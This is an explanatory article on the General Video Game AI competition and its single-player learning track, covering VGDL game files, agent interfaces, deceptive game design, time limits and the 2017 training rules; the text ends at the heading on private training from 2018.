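# The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition and its single-player learning track

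## What is the GVGAI competition, and why was it set up?

The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition is a series of contests in which computer programs, called agents, play small two-dimensional arcade games. Developers do not know beforehand exactly what their agents will face. The name also covers the open-source software that runs the contests. By July 2019 this software had 140 single-player and 60 two-player games, including versions of Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Sokoban. A game is a set of rules, and a level is one map on which those rules apply. Most games come with five levels. The organisers write both games and levels as short text files in their own format, the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). At every game tick, or time step, an agent receives some information about the state of play and must return one action, such as moving left or shooting.

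Diego Perez-Liebana, Spyridon Samothrakis, Julian Togelius, Tom Schaul and Simon Lucas ran the first competition in 2014, in which agents could try out moves in a simulator before making them. The single-player learning track, which opened in 2017, removed the simulator, so agents had to learn by playing. *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists editions of the learning track in every year from 2017 to 2021. The 2021 edition drew no entries and is the last in the published record. Perez-Liebana's project page, *General Video Game Artificial Intelligence (GVGAI)*, dates the project as a whole to 2013–2019.

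### The case against contests on a single game

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence since Alan Turing proposed chess and worked through a chess-playing procedure by hand. By the early 2010s, they could enter contests in Go, Super Mario Bros, StarCraft, Ms. Pac-Man and many other games. Nearly all of these contests covered only one game, which the founders of GVGAI considered a serious defect.

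Their usual example is the Simulated Car Racing Competition, which ran for more than five years. Entrants' controllers completed races faster over time, but *General Video Game AI*, a survey of the framework by Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), reports that the controllers also contained more and more engineering specific to the racing game, and arguably less general AI. *Introduction*, Perez-Liebana's opening chapter of a 2019 book on GVGAI, likewise notes that as lap times improved, the contest produced fewer lessons that applied to other problems. The entrants' approach was reasonable, because they wanted to win, and using knowledge of the track and the car is an easier way to win than developing a better learning algorithm.

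In *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues argue that if entrants can tailor a program to the game, the ranking may reflect their ingenuity in tailoring and reveal little about the underlying algorithm. They expect that the winner of one such contest would probably do no better than chance in another, even if both used the same interface. In a short conference paper, *General Video Game AI*, Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues (2016) state that a champion StarCraft agent cannot play Pac-Man at all.

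Perez-Liebana and colleagues write in their 2018 survey that the surest way to stop researchers relying on game-specific engineering "is to make it impossible". Entrants therefore submit their agents first, and the organisers then run them on games that nobody outside the organising team has seen. A secret game can decide a ranking only once, because entrants at the next edition may test their agents on it before the deadline, and the organisers publish it after that edition. Every new competition therefore needs new games, which is why a quick way of writing them mattered so much to the project.

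Hiding the games rules out engineering an agent for one particular game, but entrants can still engineer for the whole family of games that VGDL can express, which all have a grid or something close to it, a character the player controls, and colliding objects. The early results suggest that entrants moved in this direction. After two years of competition, Perez-Liebana and colleagues observed in the 2016 paper that no single algorithm dominated, and that agents tended to do better if they first analysed the type of game and then picked a method to suit it. Such an agent is more general than a racing controller, but part of its skill still comes from its author's knowledge of arcade games.

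The founders also made the broader claim that the ability to play many unseen games approximates general intelligence. Perez and colleagues cautiously write that "one could also argue" this, and connect it with earlier theoretical work that proposed estimating an agent's intelligence from its performance on games sampled from a large space of possible games. The argument that hidden games test algorithms more fairly does not depend on this claim.

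### From a seminar to a competition

The idea for the competition took shape at a May 2012 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In *General video game playing* (2013), a chapter that came out of the seminar, Levine, Congdon and colleagues proposed extending an existing contest, General Game Playing, from board games to video games. Stanford University's Logic Group had launched that contest in 2005. Its agents receive the rules of an unfamiliar game, usually a turn-based board game, written in a logical language, and have time to reason about them. Levine and colleagues wanted agents to play fast, partly random games and to find out for themselves how each game responds to their actions and what earns points.

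Researchers chose arcade games for their intermediate complexity. They are more complex than simple board games, because the player must keep making decisions while other things move, but far simpler than the world a robot faces. The goals are clear and the actions are few. The Atari 2600 console's joystick and single button, for example, allow 18 possible moves per time step.

A companion chapter by Ebner, Levine and colleagues, *Towards a Video Game Description Language*, dealt with how to write the games down. The Stanford language was unsuitable because it suited only turn-taking games without hidden information, and it was so wordy that a definition of tic-tac-toe ran to three pages. The chapter sketched a language that a person could read easily and a computer could turn directly into a playable game. In 2013, Schaul's *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive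 Learning* supplied a working version in Python, with a dozen or so sample games that each needed at most 40 lines of description.

The organisers rewrote Schaul's software in Java for the competition. Perez-Liebana explains in *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework* that they needed a simulator fast enough for agents that plan ahead. The first contest took place at the 2014 IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games and used 30 games in three sets of ten. Entrants had full access to the first set. They could test their agents on the second through a web server that returned results without revealing the games. The third set stayed secret and determined the ranking. The contest received 14 entries, and the winning agent, by Adrien Couëtoux, won 51.2% of its games. In 2015 the contest ran in three legs at three conferences and drew more than 70 submissions. The winning agents in those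 two years won about half their games on average, so the hidden games were hard even for agents with a simulator.

### The tracks

In the original contest, single-player planning, an agent plays ten hidden games with the help of the simulator. From 2016 the organisers added further contests, or "tracks", on the same software. *The 2016 Two-Player GVGAI Competition* (Gaina, Couëtoux and colleagues, 2017) describes the two-player planning track, in which two agents play the same game and move simultaneously. Some of the games are competitive and some cooperative, and the agents must work out which kind they are playing. The single-player learning track followed in 2017, and its agents play without the simulator.

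In the other two tracks, entrants submit programs that make content. For the level generation track, first held in 2016, they write a program that can build levels for any game it is given. *General video game level generation* (2016) adds that people should enjoy playing the levels, and human judges choose the winner. *General Video Game Rule Generation*, by Khalifa, Green and colleagues, defines rule generation as producing rules that turn a given level into a game. The rule generation track opened in 2017 and received no submissions that year or the next.

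### Planning with a simulator, learning without one

The simulator in the planning tracks is called a forward model. It lets an agent copy the current state of the game and advance the copy by one tick under an action the agent chooses. For example, an agent playing Aliens, the GVGAI version of Space Invaders, can copy the state, shoot in the copy, run it on for twenty ticks and check the score. It can then discard that copy and try moving left from the same starting state. The agent repeats this as often as it can in the 40 milliseconds it has for each decision, then makes the most promising move in the real game. A planning agent never sees the text of the game's rules, but the forward model applies them correctly. Many of the games are partly random, so a simulated future is only one of several that could occur.

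Planning agents are quick to deploy because they need no practice on a game before playing it. Success in the planning tracks is mainly evidence of how well an agent searches, since an agent may win a game through well-chosen simulations without learning anything about it.

The plan for the competition included a track without a forward model from the start. Levine and colleagues listed three design choices: whether agents see the screen image or a list of objects, whether they see the whole state or only a first-person view, and whether they have a forward model. Together these gave eight possible tracks. Schaul's Python version also included demonstrations of agents that learned without a model. The competition began with planning, and in 2016 the organisers announced a learning track in which agents would play each game many times before evaluation. They said they wanted to encourage research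 on learning over repeated plays.

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile adopted the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, as their usual test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) concede that GVGAI had until then been worse than the Atari collection for testing learning agents. They suggest that the first learning entries may have been weak because of infrastructure, and they built a new interface, GVGAI Gym, so that researchers could connect standard learning programs to the games.

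### How an agent learns from playing

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. After each action the agent may receive a reward, a number that in GVGAI normally comes from the change in the game's score. In Aliens, destroying an alien adds 2 points and losing the ship subtracts 1. An episode is one complete play, from the start until a win, a loss or the time limit. In the track, as Liu describes it in *Learning in GVGAI*, the agent plays the actual game for many episodes and tries to improve. The agent's policy is a mapping from what it observes to what it does. The aim of learning is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over an episode, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than early ones. Liu also points out that the agent's real task is to win, but nobody tells it what counts as winning, and in puzzle games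 the score may stay flat until the very end.

Q-learning is the simplest of the algorithms that appear in later sections. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays well from then on. After each action it sees a reward r and a new state s′, and corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

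The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. α sets how large a correction the agent makes, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it discounts later rewards. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates start at zero. If an action immediately scores a 2-point hit, its estimate rises to 1. The next time the agent takes the action that leads to the state where it scored the hit, the estimate for that earlier action rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, although the action earned no points itself. Over many episodes, the estimates for moves further back also come to reflect the reward they led to. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum.

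A table of such estimates is hopeless when the agent sees the game as an image, because there are far too many possible screens. Three algorithms that use neural networks instead serve as baselines in most GVGAI experiments:

- DQN, short for deep Q-network, trains a neural network to estimate Q from the screen image, so that similar screens can share what the agent has learned.
- A2C, or advantage actor-critic, trains a network to produce both a policy and a prediction of future reward, and makes actions more likely when they turn out better than predicted, with experience from several copies of the game at once.
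- PPO, proximal policy optimisation, also adjusts a policy directly but limits how far a single update can change it, which makes training steadier.

### New levels and new games

"Generalisation" has two meanings in this literature, and results about one are easily mistaken for results about the other. Hu and colleagues distinguish an agent that does well on unseen levels of a game it has practised from an agent that has trained on some games and does well on new ones. Liu asks a research question about each kind. The first is whether an agent trained on a few levels of a game can play other levels of that game well, like a warehouse robot that must do the same task in different picking areas. The second is whether an agent that has learned one game can learn a different game faster than an agent starting from nothing, like a tennis player who takes up badminton and improves more quickly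 than someone who has played neither.

GVGAI was set up to test agents on new games, and the planning tracks do this. The learning track instead ranks agents on hidden levels. From 2018 its organisers published the three competition games in advance, with two levels of each for practice, and kept only the remaining levels secret. Entrants could again study the games and build agents for them, as the car-racing entrants had done, but they could not rely on an agent that had only memorised a good sequence of moves for the practice levels.

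## How are the games written, and which ones has the learning track used?

A VGDL game's rules are in one text file, and each level's map is in its own file. Perez-Liebana notes that because these files are separate from the game engine, researchers can add a game without recompiling the software and can write a variant of an existing game within minutes.

The game file has four parts:

- The sprite set lists the objects in the game, called sprites, and gives each one a type of behaviour. The sprite that the player controls is the avatar.
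- The interaction set contains the rules for what happens when two sprites collide, including any change in the score.
- The termination set contains the conditions that end the game, each marked as a win or a loss.
- The level mapping pairs the characters in the level files with the sprites they stand for.

The files can be short because the engine already contains the common behaviours. To make a bullet, an author gives it the type `Missile`, which makes it fly in a straight line, and sets only its direction and speed. The game file for Aliens is 37 lines long, including blank lines.

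### Aliens, line by line

In Aliens the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at aliens that come down from above. These are the main lines of the sprite set, without the settings for pictures:

```
avatar > FlakAvatar stype=sam
missile > Missile
    sam > orientation=UP singleton=True
    bomb > orientation=DOWN speed=0.5
alien > Bomber stype=bomb prob=0.01 cooldown=3 speed=0.8
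portalSlow > SpawnPoint stype=alienBlue cooldown=16 total=20
```

The sprite's name is to the left of the `>` sign, and its type and settings are to the right. A `FlakAvatar` can move only left and right, and produces another sprite, here the player's bullet `sam`, when the player chooses the action "use". The lines for `sam` and `bomb` are indented under `missile`, so both inherit its straight flight. The bullet travels up at the default speed of one grid cell per tick, and the bomb falls at half that speed. With `singleton=True`, only one bullet can be on the screen at a time, as in the original Space Invaders. An alien acts once every three ticks and has a 1% chance of dropping a bomb each time, which makes the game random. The portal releases 20 aliens, one every 16 ticks.

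The interaction set includes these rules:

```
alien EOS > turnAround
base bomb > killBoth
base sam > killBoth scoreChange=1
avatar alien bomb > killSprite scoreChange=-1
alien sam > killSprite scoreChange=2
```

`EOS` stands for the end of the screen. An alien that reaches it moves down one cell and reverses direction, which produces the zigzag descent of the original game. A base is one block of the shelters near the ship, and a bomb or bullet that hits a block disappears along with it. The fourth line combines two rules, so the player loses the ship and a point if the ship touches either an alien or a bomb. The last line awards 2 points for shooting an alien.

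Two lines decide how the game ends:

```
SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
MultiSpriteCounter stype1=portal stype2=alien limit=0 win=True
```

The player loses when no avatar is left and wins when no portals or aliens are left. A portal disappears once it has released its last alien.

In the level mapping, a full stop means empty background, `0` a block of shelter, `A` the avatar, and `1` or `2` a slow or a fast portal. A level file is a grid of these characters. Two of the framework's own Aliens levels are 30 characters wide and 11 high, but a much smaller one could look like this:

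```
1...........
............
..000..000..
..0.0..0.0..
.....A......
```

The fast portal releases an alien every 12 ticks, so an author can make this level harder by replacing the `1` with a `2`.

Small edits to the game file can change what an agent ought to do. Under the rules above, the player earns a point for every block of its own shelter that it shoots. The 20 aliens from one portal are worth 40 points in all, so an agent that learns from the score has some reason to demolish its own cover. Suppose an author changes the third interaction rule to:

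```
base sam > killBoth scoreChange=-1
```

The game looks the same and has the same controls, but the agent now does better if it shoots around the shelters. An author can change the mechanics just as easily. For example, deleting `singleton=True` lets the player fire a stream of bullets. Agents can discover such changes only by playing.

### What the language leaves out

Until 2017, every VGDL game ran on a grid, and sprites could face in only four directions. An update that year allowed movement in any direction and gave sprites mass, friction and gravity. At each tick, a sprite with friction f keeps a fraction 1 − f of its speed, and gravity adds a downward push proportional to its mass. The bat in the GVGAI version of Arkanoid has a friction of 0.2, so it loses a fifth of its speed per tick when nothing else acts on it. The update also allowed games such as Lunar Lander, which need finer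 control than a grid offers.

VGDL still requires an avatar, so Tetris and Candy Crush, in which the player does not steer a character, would need many extra instructions and workarounds. Perez-Liebana also concedes that VGDL games that people really enjoy are hard to write, and that the difficulty of writing complex games limits the challenges researchers can set for agents.

### The size and variety of the collection

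The collection began with 30 single-player games in 2014, and each later edition of the planning competition added ten more. *General Video Game AI: Learning from Screen Capture* (Kunanusont, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2017) reports 140 games by April 2017, 100 of them single-player. Perez-Liebana and colleagues counted 120 single-player and 60 two-player games in their 2018 survey, and by July 2019 there were 140 single-player and 60 two-player games. *Rolling Horizon NEAT for General Video Game Playing* (2020) gives a total of more than 180, including two-player games. The learning track can use only the single-player games.

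The games differ in how often they reward the player. Perez and colleagues classified the scoring of the 30 games of 2014. In 21 of them, the score rises in small steps, as in Aliens. Another six give points only for winning. In Frogs, the player scores a single point for reaching the exit. The remaining three have small regular rewards and one very large one. In Eggomania, the player gets 1 point for each egg saved and 100 for killing the chicken. The organisers kept games of this last kind out of the public set to see whether any entrant's agent would find the large reward by itself.

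For the later learning games, Hu and colleagues distinguish dense rewards, which come often and follow particular events; periodic rewards, which arrive at fixed intervals; and sparse rewards, which are few and far apart. Sparse rewards are especially hard for a learning agent that starts with random moves, because it may play many episodes without scoring, and until it scores it can't tell good moves from bad ones.

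Most of the games involve chance, but some are deterministic. In *Neural Game Engine*, Bamford and Lucas (2020) trained neural networks to predict the next screen and reward in ten deterministic GVGAI games. In a deterministic game, an agent can win a level every time by repeating a sequence of moves that won it once. Such a sequence may fail in a game like Aliens, where the bombs fall at different moments in each episode, so the agent has to react to what is on the screen.

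The games also call for different skills. Kunanusont and colleagues tested their agent on three games about finding an exit (Grid-world, Escape and Labyrinth) and three random shooting games (Aliens, Sheriff and Eggomania). Puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, require planning several moves ahead. Even a simple rule such as "keep away from moving things" does not work in every game. In Infection the player should collide with certain moving characters, but in Portals such a collision is fatal. When time runs out, the player wins Whackamole but loses Sokoban.

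### The learning track's first games, 2017 and 2018

In 2017 the organisers used ten games that already served as training set 1 of that year's planning competition. Liu does not name or describe the games, but the reported scores indicate that they varied widely. The organisers dropped one game because of bugs. Among the other nine, the best planning agent averaged exactly 1 point in three and about 31,700 in another, so a learning agent that relies on the score must cope with rewards of very different sizes.

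The 2018 learning track used three games that had little in common. The first was a version of Aliens in which the avatar could move and shoot in all four directions, whereas in the original it moves in two and shoots in one. The second was Lights On, a puzzle won by turning on the lights at the right-hand end of the screen. The third was a modified version of DeceptiCoins, a game researchers designed to mislead agents.

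### Deceptive games

*Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) defines a deceptive game as one whose rewards, or other aspects of its design, lead an agent away from the best policy. The paper notes that VGDL games have similar numbers of actions and similar-sized levels, yet agents find some easy and others nearly impossible, and different types of agent struggle with different games. It offers rewards as one explanation for these differences. An agent cannot examine every possible future, so it relies on shortcuts, and a designer can build a game in which a normally sensible shortcut fails.

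DeceptiCoins misleads agents that judge a move by its near-term reward, a design that Anderson and colleagues call a greed trap. Each coin is worth 1 point, and the player wins by reaching a square marked G. In the first level, the player must choose between two paths that both lead to a win. One has some coins close to the start, while the other has more coins in total, but too far away for a short-sighted agent to consider. Once the player enters a path, a wall closes behind the player. The second level adds piranhas that chase the player and kill on contact. In the third, a simple path leads to the exit and a risky one leads to many coins. If the player spends too long collecting them, the piranhas cut off the exit.

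The agent can see everything it needs to choose correctly. With a forward model and unlimited time, it would simulate both paths to the end and compare them. Anderson and colleagues ran 36 planning agents ten times on each level. The agents took the richer path in 116 of 360 plays of the first level. They met the researchers' standard in 79 plays of the second level, where it was a win with at least 5 points, and in 138 plays of the third, where it was a win with at least 10.

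Short-sightedness does not fully explain these results. A simple greedy search chose the higher-scoring path in all ten of its plays of the first level, although it should have been the easiest agent to mislead. The agent that had won the 2014 competition never chose that path. Taking the lower-scoring path in that level may also not be a mistake. Both paths end in a win, so the lower-scoring one is worse only if the contest counts points as well as victories.

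A learning agent can fall into the same trap for a different reason. If it finds the nearby coins in its first few episodes, it raises its estimates for the moves that lead to them and chooses those moves more often. It may then seldom follow the other path far enough to learn what it is worth. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) treats deceptive games as a way to expose general weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning, including trouble with delayed rewards and with rules of thumb that suddenly stop working. Anderson and colleagues built a game with such a rule, WaferThinMints, in which the first nine pieces of food each earn a point and the tenth kills the player.

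Some games had this property unintentionally. Butterflies, one of the public games of 2014, prompted the research on deception. The player wins by catching all the butterflies, at 2 points each, but every butterfly that touches a cocoon produces more butterflies. A player who guards one cocoon and lets the others open can therefore score far more than one who wins as quickly as possible.

### The games of 2019 to 2021

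The games used in the 2019 edition are uncertain. Hu and colleagues write that the organisers designed three new games for every edition, but they do not name the 2019 games. Their statement is also unreliable for any single year, because Liu reports that the 2017 games came from an existing set and that two of the three 2018 games were adaptations.

For 2020 Hu and colleagues give the rules in full. The organisers chose one game for each pattern of reward:

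- GoldDigger has dense rewards. The player must collect every jewel within 2,000 ticks and loses on touching a monster. Each jewel adds to the score, and so does killing a monster, which means that an agent can gain points by taking the risk of approaching one. The highest possible scores on the two practice levels are 167 and 98.
- TreasureKeeper has periodic rewards. The player pushes objects around, as in Sokoban, to keep monsters away from the avatar and from some treasure chests. The game is lost as soon as a monster touches either. Points arrive every 100 ticks, and the player wins if the avatar and all the chests survive for more than 600 ticks.
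- WaterPuzzle has sparse rewards. Apart from the maze itself, a level contains only the avatar, a key and a door. The player has 1,500 ticks to fetch the key and then touch the door. The recorded scores of 0, 5 and 15 imply that the key is worth 5 points and the door another 10.

Hu and colleagues consider WaterPuzzle extremely easy for people, who presumably recognise a key and a door at once. A learning agent doesn't recognise them and may wander through the maze for a long time before it touches the key by accident. They call TreasureKeeper deceptive, though for a different reason than DeceptiCoins. Pushing a box into a monster's way helps the player survive but earns no immediate reward. The periodic points sometimes arrive while the avatar is pushing a box that protects nothing, so an agent may learn to push boxes whether or not this helps.

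The 2021 games, TrappedHero, BraveKeeper and GreedyMouse, followed the same scheme. Hu and colleagues do not explain the games' rules, but they label the rewards dense, periodic and sparse, respectively. The first and last labels are probably swapped. Possible scores in TrappedHero range only from 0 to 15, the same as in WaterPuzzle, while those in GreedyMouse range from −70 to 98 across its five levels, which is much closer to GoldDigger's range.

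## What does a learning agent see, and what can it do?

In the learning track, the Java engine runs the game as a server, and the agent is a separate client program that exchanges messages with it. The organisers built the first interface of this kind for the 2017 competition. Entrants could write learning agents in Java or Python, while planning agents had to be in Java. Many popular machine learning libraries are for Python, and according to GVGAI's *Single Player Learning Track Specifications*, the organisers installed one of them, TensorFlow, on the competition server.

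### The 2017 interface, step by step

An entrant writes a class named `Agent`, and the framework runs parts of it at four points, which Liu sets out:

- When a new game begins, the framework creates the agent by running its constructor. It does this only once per game, so the agent can keep what it learns from one play to the next.
- Before each play, the framework calls `init` and passes it the opening state.
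- At every tick it calls `act`, which receives the current state and must return one action.
- When a play ends, it calls `result` with the final state. During training, `result` also returns the number of the level the agent will play next.

An agent can also send `abort` instead of an action, which ends the play early. This saves training time if the agent is making no progress.

The six possible actions are left, right, up, down, "use" and "nil", which does nothing. Each game allows only some of them, but nil is always available. "Use" covers whatever the avatar can do besides moving, such as shooting in Aliens. In GoldDigger, the avatar uses it to dig through dirt, gather gold and diamonds, and kill monsters (Dockhorn and Lucas, 2020, *Local Forward Model Learning for GVGAI Games*). Movement also varies between games. The GoldDigger avatar can move only in the direction it faces, so the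 first "left" may just turn it and the second moves it. The agent receives a list of the available actions without explanation and has to learn what they do by trying them.

At each tick, the agent can also choose to receive the game state as structured text (JSON), a screenshot, or both. The choice applies until the agent changes it.

### What the text description contains

This is a shortened version of an example that Liu gives:

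```
gameScore=8.0, gameTick=150, gameWinner=NO_WINNER
worldDimension=[230.0, 200.0], blockSize=10
availableActions=[ACTION_USE, ACTION_LEFT, ACTION_RIGHT]
avatarResources={}
observationGrid={
    Observation{category=6, itype=11, obsID=733, position=150.0 : 40.0}
    ...
}
```

After 150 ticks the agent has 8 points, and the game is still running. The level is 230 by 200 pixels with 10-pixel grid cells, so it has 23 columns and 20 rows. The avatar can move only sideways, like the ship in Aliens, and is carrying nothing.

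Each `Observation` describes one sprite. The `category` is a broad class, such as static objects, characters, portals or resources that the avatar can collect. Category 6 is for movable sprites. The `itype` identifies the kind of sprite, and the `obsID` identifies the individual sprite. Sprite 733's position puts it in column 15 and row 4, counting from zero. No field gives a sprite's speed, but the agent can work it out by following the same `obsID` over several ticks. If sprite 733 is at 150 : 50 on the next tick, it has moved down one cell.

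Like a planning agent, a learning agent never receives the VGDL file, so it isn't told the rules for collisions, scoring and winning. In Aliens, for instance, it can see where the bombs are but not that they kill the player or that each alien drops them at random. Perez-Liebana notes that the observations also leave out any sprite that the game's author has marked as hidden.

The categories give limited help with a new game. Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that a portal may produce other sprites or be an entrance or exit. An agent that has learned to avoid portals because enemies come out of them could therefore do badly in a game it wins by reaching one. The `itype` numbers help even less, since they identify kinds of sprite only within a single game.

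Planning agents also receive a history of collisions involving the avatar or anything it has produced, such as a bullet. Published accounts differ on whether learning agents receive it. Perez-Liebana writes that learning agents get the same information as planning agents, apart from the forward model, but Liu's comparison of the interfaces lists the history as unavailable to them. Liu's account is more specific and probably more reliable. Without the history, an agent has to infer collisions from their effects. If an alien and a bullet disappear on the same tick and the score rises by 2, the bullet probably hit the alien.

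A screenshot shows the same moment without separating it into objects. The game in the example has 460 grid cells, but a picture of it has 46,000 pixels. From these, the agent must learn which groups of pixels form a sprite and which sprites are of the same kind, while the text description provides both. None of the agents submitted in 2017 used the screenshots.

### The time limits

The time limits on each decision came from the planning tracks. The constructor and each call to `init` may take up to 1 second. Each call to `act` may take up to 40 milliseconds, which allows 25 decisions a second. If an agent takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the engine replaces its action with nil, and the avatar does nothing for that tick. An agent that takes more than 50 milliseconds is out of the competition and loses the game.

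Perez-Liebana and colleagues say that these rules preserve the real-time character of the games. The rules also restrict the methods an entrant can use, especially because the competition server was an ordinary Intel Core i5 machine with 4 GB of memory. A learning agent has 40 milliseconds to choose each action, including any time it spends correcting its estimates during play. It can leave longer calculations until the end of a play, because `result` has no time limit of its own, but they still count towards the total training time, which was five minutes per game in 2017.

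Torrado and colleagues point out that the clock counts only the time the agent itself uses, not the time the engine needs to advance the game, write out the new state and send it to the agent. A training phase that was officially five minutes long could therefore take several hours. In 2018 the organisers raised the limit for each action to 100 milliseconds.

### GVGAI Gym

OpenAI Gym is a software library that gives many test environments the same few commands, so a learning program written for one can run on the others. Ruben Rodriguez Torrado and Philip Bontrager, then doctoral students at New York University, connected GVGAI to Gym in 2018. The organisers used their interface, GVGAI Gym, for that year's learning competition.

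A complete agent that plays Aliens at random needs only a few lines of Python:

```
env = gym.make('gvgai-aliens-lvl0-v0')
screen = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = env.action_space.sample()
    screen, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

Levels are numbered from zero, so the first line opens the first level of Aliens. The second level of Zelda would be `gvgai-zelda-lvl1-v0`. The `reset` command starts a play and returns the first screenshot. Each `step` carries out one action and returns the next screenshot, the reward and a value that shows whether the play is over. In this example `sample` picks the action at random, but a learning program would use its policy to choose.

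The agent no longer has the text description. According to Justesen, Torrado and colleagues in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), GVGAI Gym gives the agent only the pixels, the change in score and whether it has won or lost. Dockhorn and Lucas, who used the Python client of the 2020 competition, also list the available actions. They note that the picture always covers the whole level, so the agent never has to deal with a moving camera.

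In return, researchers could use existing learning programs almost unchanged. In a set of exercises, Liu recommends GVGAI Gym over the 2017 interface and directs readers to OpenAI Baselines, a collection of standard algorithms, and to an improved version, Stable Baselines. Torrado and colleagues took DQN, A2C and a refined form of DQN from OpenAI Baselines for their experiments. They used an existing neural network designed for Atari games and kept most of its settings.

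| | Planning interface | 2017 learning interface | GVGAI Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model | Yes | No | No |
| What the agent receives | Java object describing the sprites | JSON text, screenshot or both | Screenshot |
| History of collisions | Yes | No, according to Liu | No |
| Language | Java | Java or Python | Python |
| Time per action in competition | 40 ms | 40 ms | 100 ms in 2018 |

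### Slow communication

The games in GVGAI Gym still run in the Java engine, which sends every screenshot to Python through a local port, a channel between two programs on the same computer. Torrado and colleagues estimated that training would take a few times longer than on Atari games, and said that work on faster communication was under way. The software was last changed in January 2020, according to *GVGAI_GYM*, its entry in the ecosyste.ms index of open-source code.

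*Griddly* (2020), a paper that presents a rival engine for grid games, reports that GVGAI Gym produces about 19 screenshots per second. The test ran Sokoban with an agent that moved at random, so the figure includes no learning time. At that rate, a million screenshots take more than 14 hours, compared with less than 15 minutes at the slowest rate the paper reports for Griddly. The paper was promoting a faster engine, and speeds depend on the computer, but the computer alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The result may still be compatible with the milder estimate by Torrado and colleagues, because they were describing training as a whole, and the network's own calculations take up part of that time however fast the game runs.

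Slow communication did not count against an agent in the competition, but it limited how much practice a researcher could give the agent. Deep learning algorithms usually need a lot of practice, and Torrado and colleagues allowed a modest one million frames per game.

### Levels of different sizes

A screenshot's size depends on the size of the level, and a standard neural network cannot handle images of varying size. The one that Torrado and colleagues used has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A convolutional layer moves small filters across the picture, so it can process a picture of almost any size, but a larger picture produces more output. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each input, so the network's designer must fix the number of inputs in advance.

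At 10 pixels to a cell, one of the framework's own Aliens levels, 30 cells wide and 11 high, gives a picture of 300 by 110 pixels. The small 12-by-5 Aliens level shown earlier gives one of 120 by 50. If the filters stay inside the edges of the picture, the third convolutional layer produces 34 × 10 × 64 = 21,760 numbers for the first level and 11 × 2 × 64 = 1,408 for the second. The next layer has 256 units, so it needs about 5.6 million weights for the first level and 360,000 for the second. A network built for the first level therefore cannot choose a move on the second.

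The same difficulty arises with the network's output when an agent changes games. The last layer has one output for each available action, so a game with four actions and a game with six need different networks.

In the 2018 competition, the organisers could not run their three deep learning baselines on the modified DeceptiCoins because its levels differed in size. The baselines therefore have no scores for that game, so the results don't show whether they could have avoided its trap.

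One remedy is to stretch or shrink every screenshot to a fixed size, such as the 84-by-84 square common in Atari research, but this distorts the sprites. An alien that fills one cell would become about 3 pixels wide and 8 high in the larger Aliens level, but 7 wide and 17 high in the smaller one. The network would have to learn that both shapes represent the same thing. Padding small levels with blank pixels avoids the distortion, but the researcher has to guess how large the hidden levels might be. Kunanusont and colleagues met this problem before GVGAI Gym existed and had to extend DQN to support any screen size.

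Dockhorn and Lucas instead recover the grid from the picture. Their agent isn't given the cell size, so it tries every size that divides the picture evenly and compares how many different tiles each one produces. A size of 10 pixels worked well for all the games they used. Animation and image compression can make two pictures of the same object differ slightly, so the agent treats tiles as identical if the correlation between their pixels is above 0.85. The result is one number per cell, which is close to the information in the JSON description that GVGAI Gym had dropped. The agent then considers each cell together with its neighbours, so level size no longer matters. If a new kind of sprite first appears in a hidden level, the agent mistakes it for the known tile it most resembles.

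## How are learning agents trained, tested and ranked?

The learning track has had two sets of rules. In 2017, the organisers gave every agent a few minutes to train on each game. From 2018, entrants trained their agents themselves before submitting them.

### Five minutes per game in 2017

The 2017 competition used ten games with five levels each. Agents could practise on levels 0, 1 and 2, and the organisers ranked them on levels 3 and 4. The specifications from GVGAI set out three stages for each game:

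1. The agent plays levels 0, 1 and 2 once each, in that order.
2. The agent chooses which of these levels to play next, and keeps choosing until it has used up five minutes. If it asks for any other level, the framework picks one of the three at random.
3. The agent plays each of the two hidden levels ten times. Only these plays count towards the ranking.

The clock measured only the agent's own computing time, so faster agents got more practice. An agent that used the full 40 milliseconds for every action could take 7,500 actions, enough for seven or eight full-length plays at the framework's default limit of 1,000 ticks. Three of those plays were in the compulsory first stage. An agent that needed only 1 millisecond per action could take 300,000 actions. To take a million, still a modest number for deep learning, an agent would have had to choose each action and do all its learning in 0.3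 milliseconds per tick.

According to Liu, entrants also had to decide how to divide the time between levels, whether to use the text description or the screenshot, and whether to train one model for all the games or a separate model for each. The hidden levels were harder than the practice levels.

Agents could keep learning during the third stage, so it was not purely a test. By its tenth play of a hidden level, an agent that kept learning had already practised on that level nine times. Its results therefore reflected both how well it played a new level and how much it improved with practice.

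Under these rules, the competition tested how well a single program could learn ten different games in very little time. It did not test whether learning one game helps with the next, since the framework created a fresh agent for each game. The games were also less secret than those of the planning track. They came from one of the planning competition's training sets, which Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe as public, although Liu calls the games unknown. An entrant who guessed which set the organisers would use could have prepared for it.

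A poor result in 2017 is hard to interpret because the agent may have been too slow, divided its time badly, failed to learn the practice levels, or learned them but failed on the harder ones. Liu reports that the organisers changed the rules because no entry performed reasonably well.

### Private training from 2018

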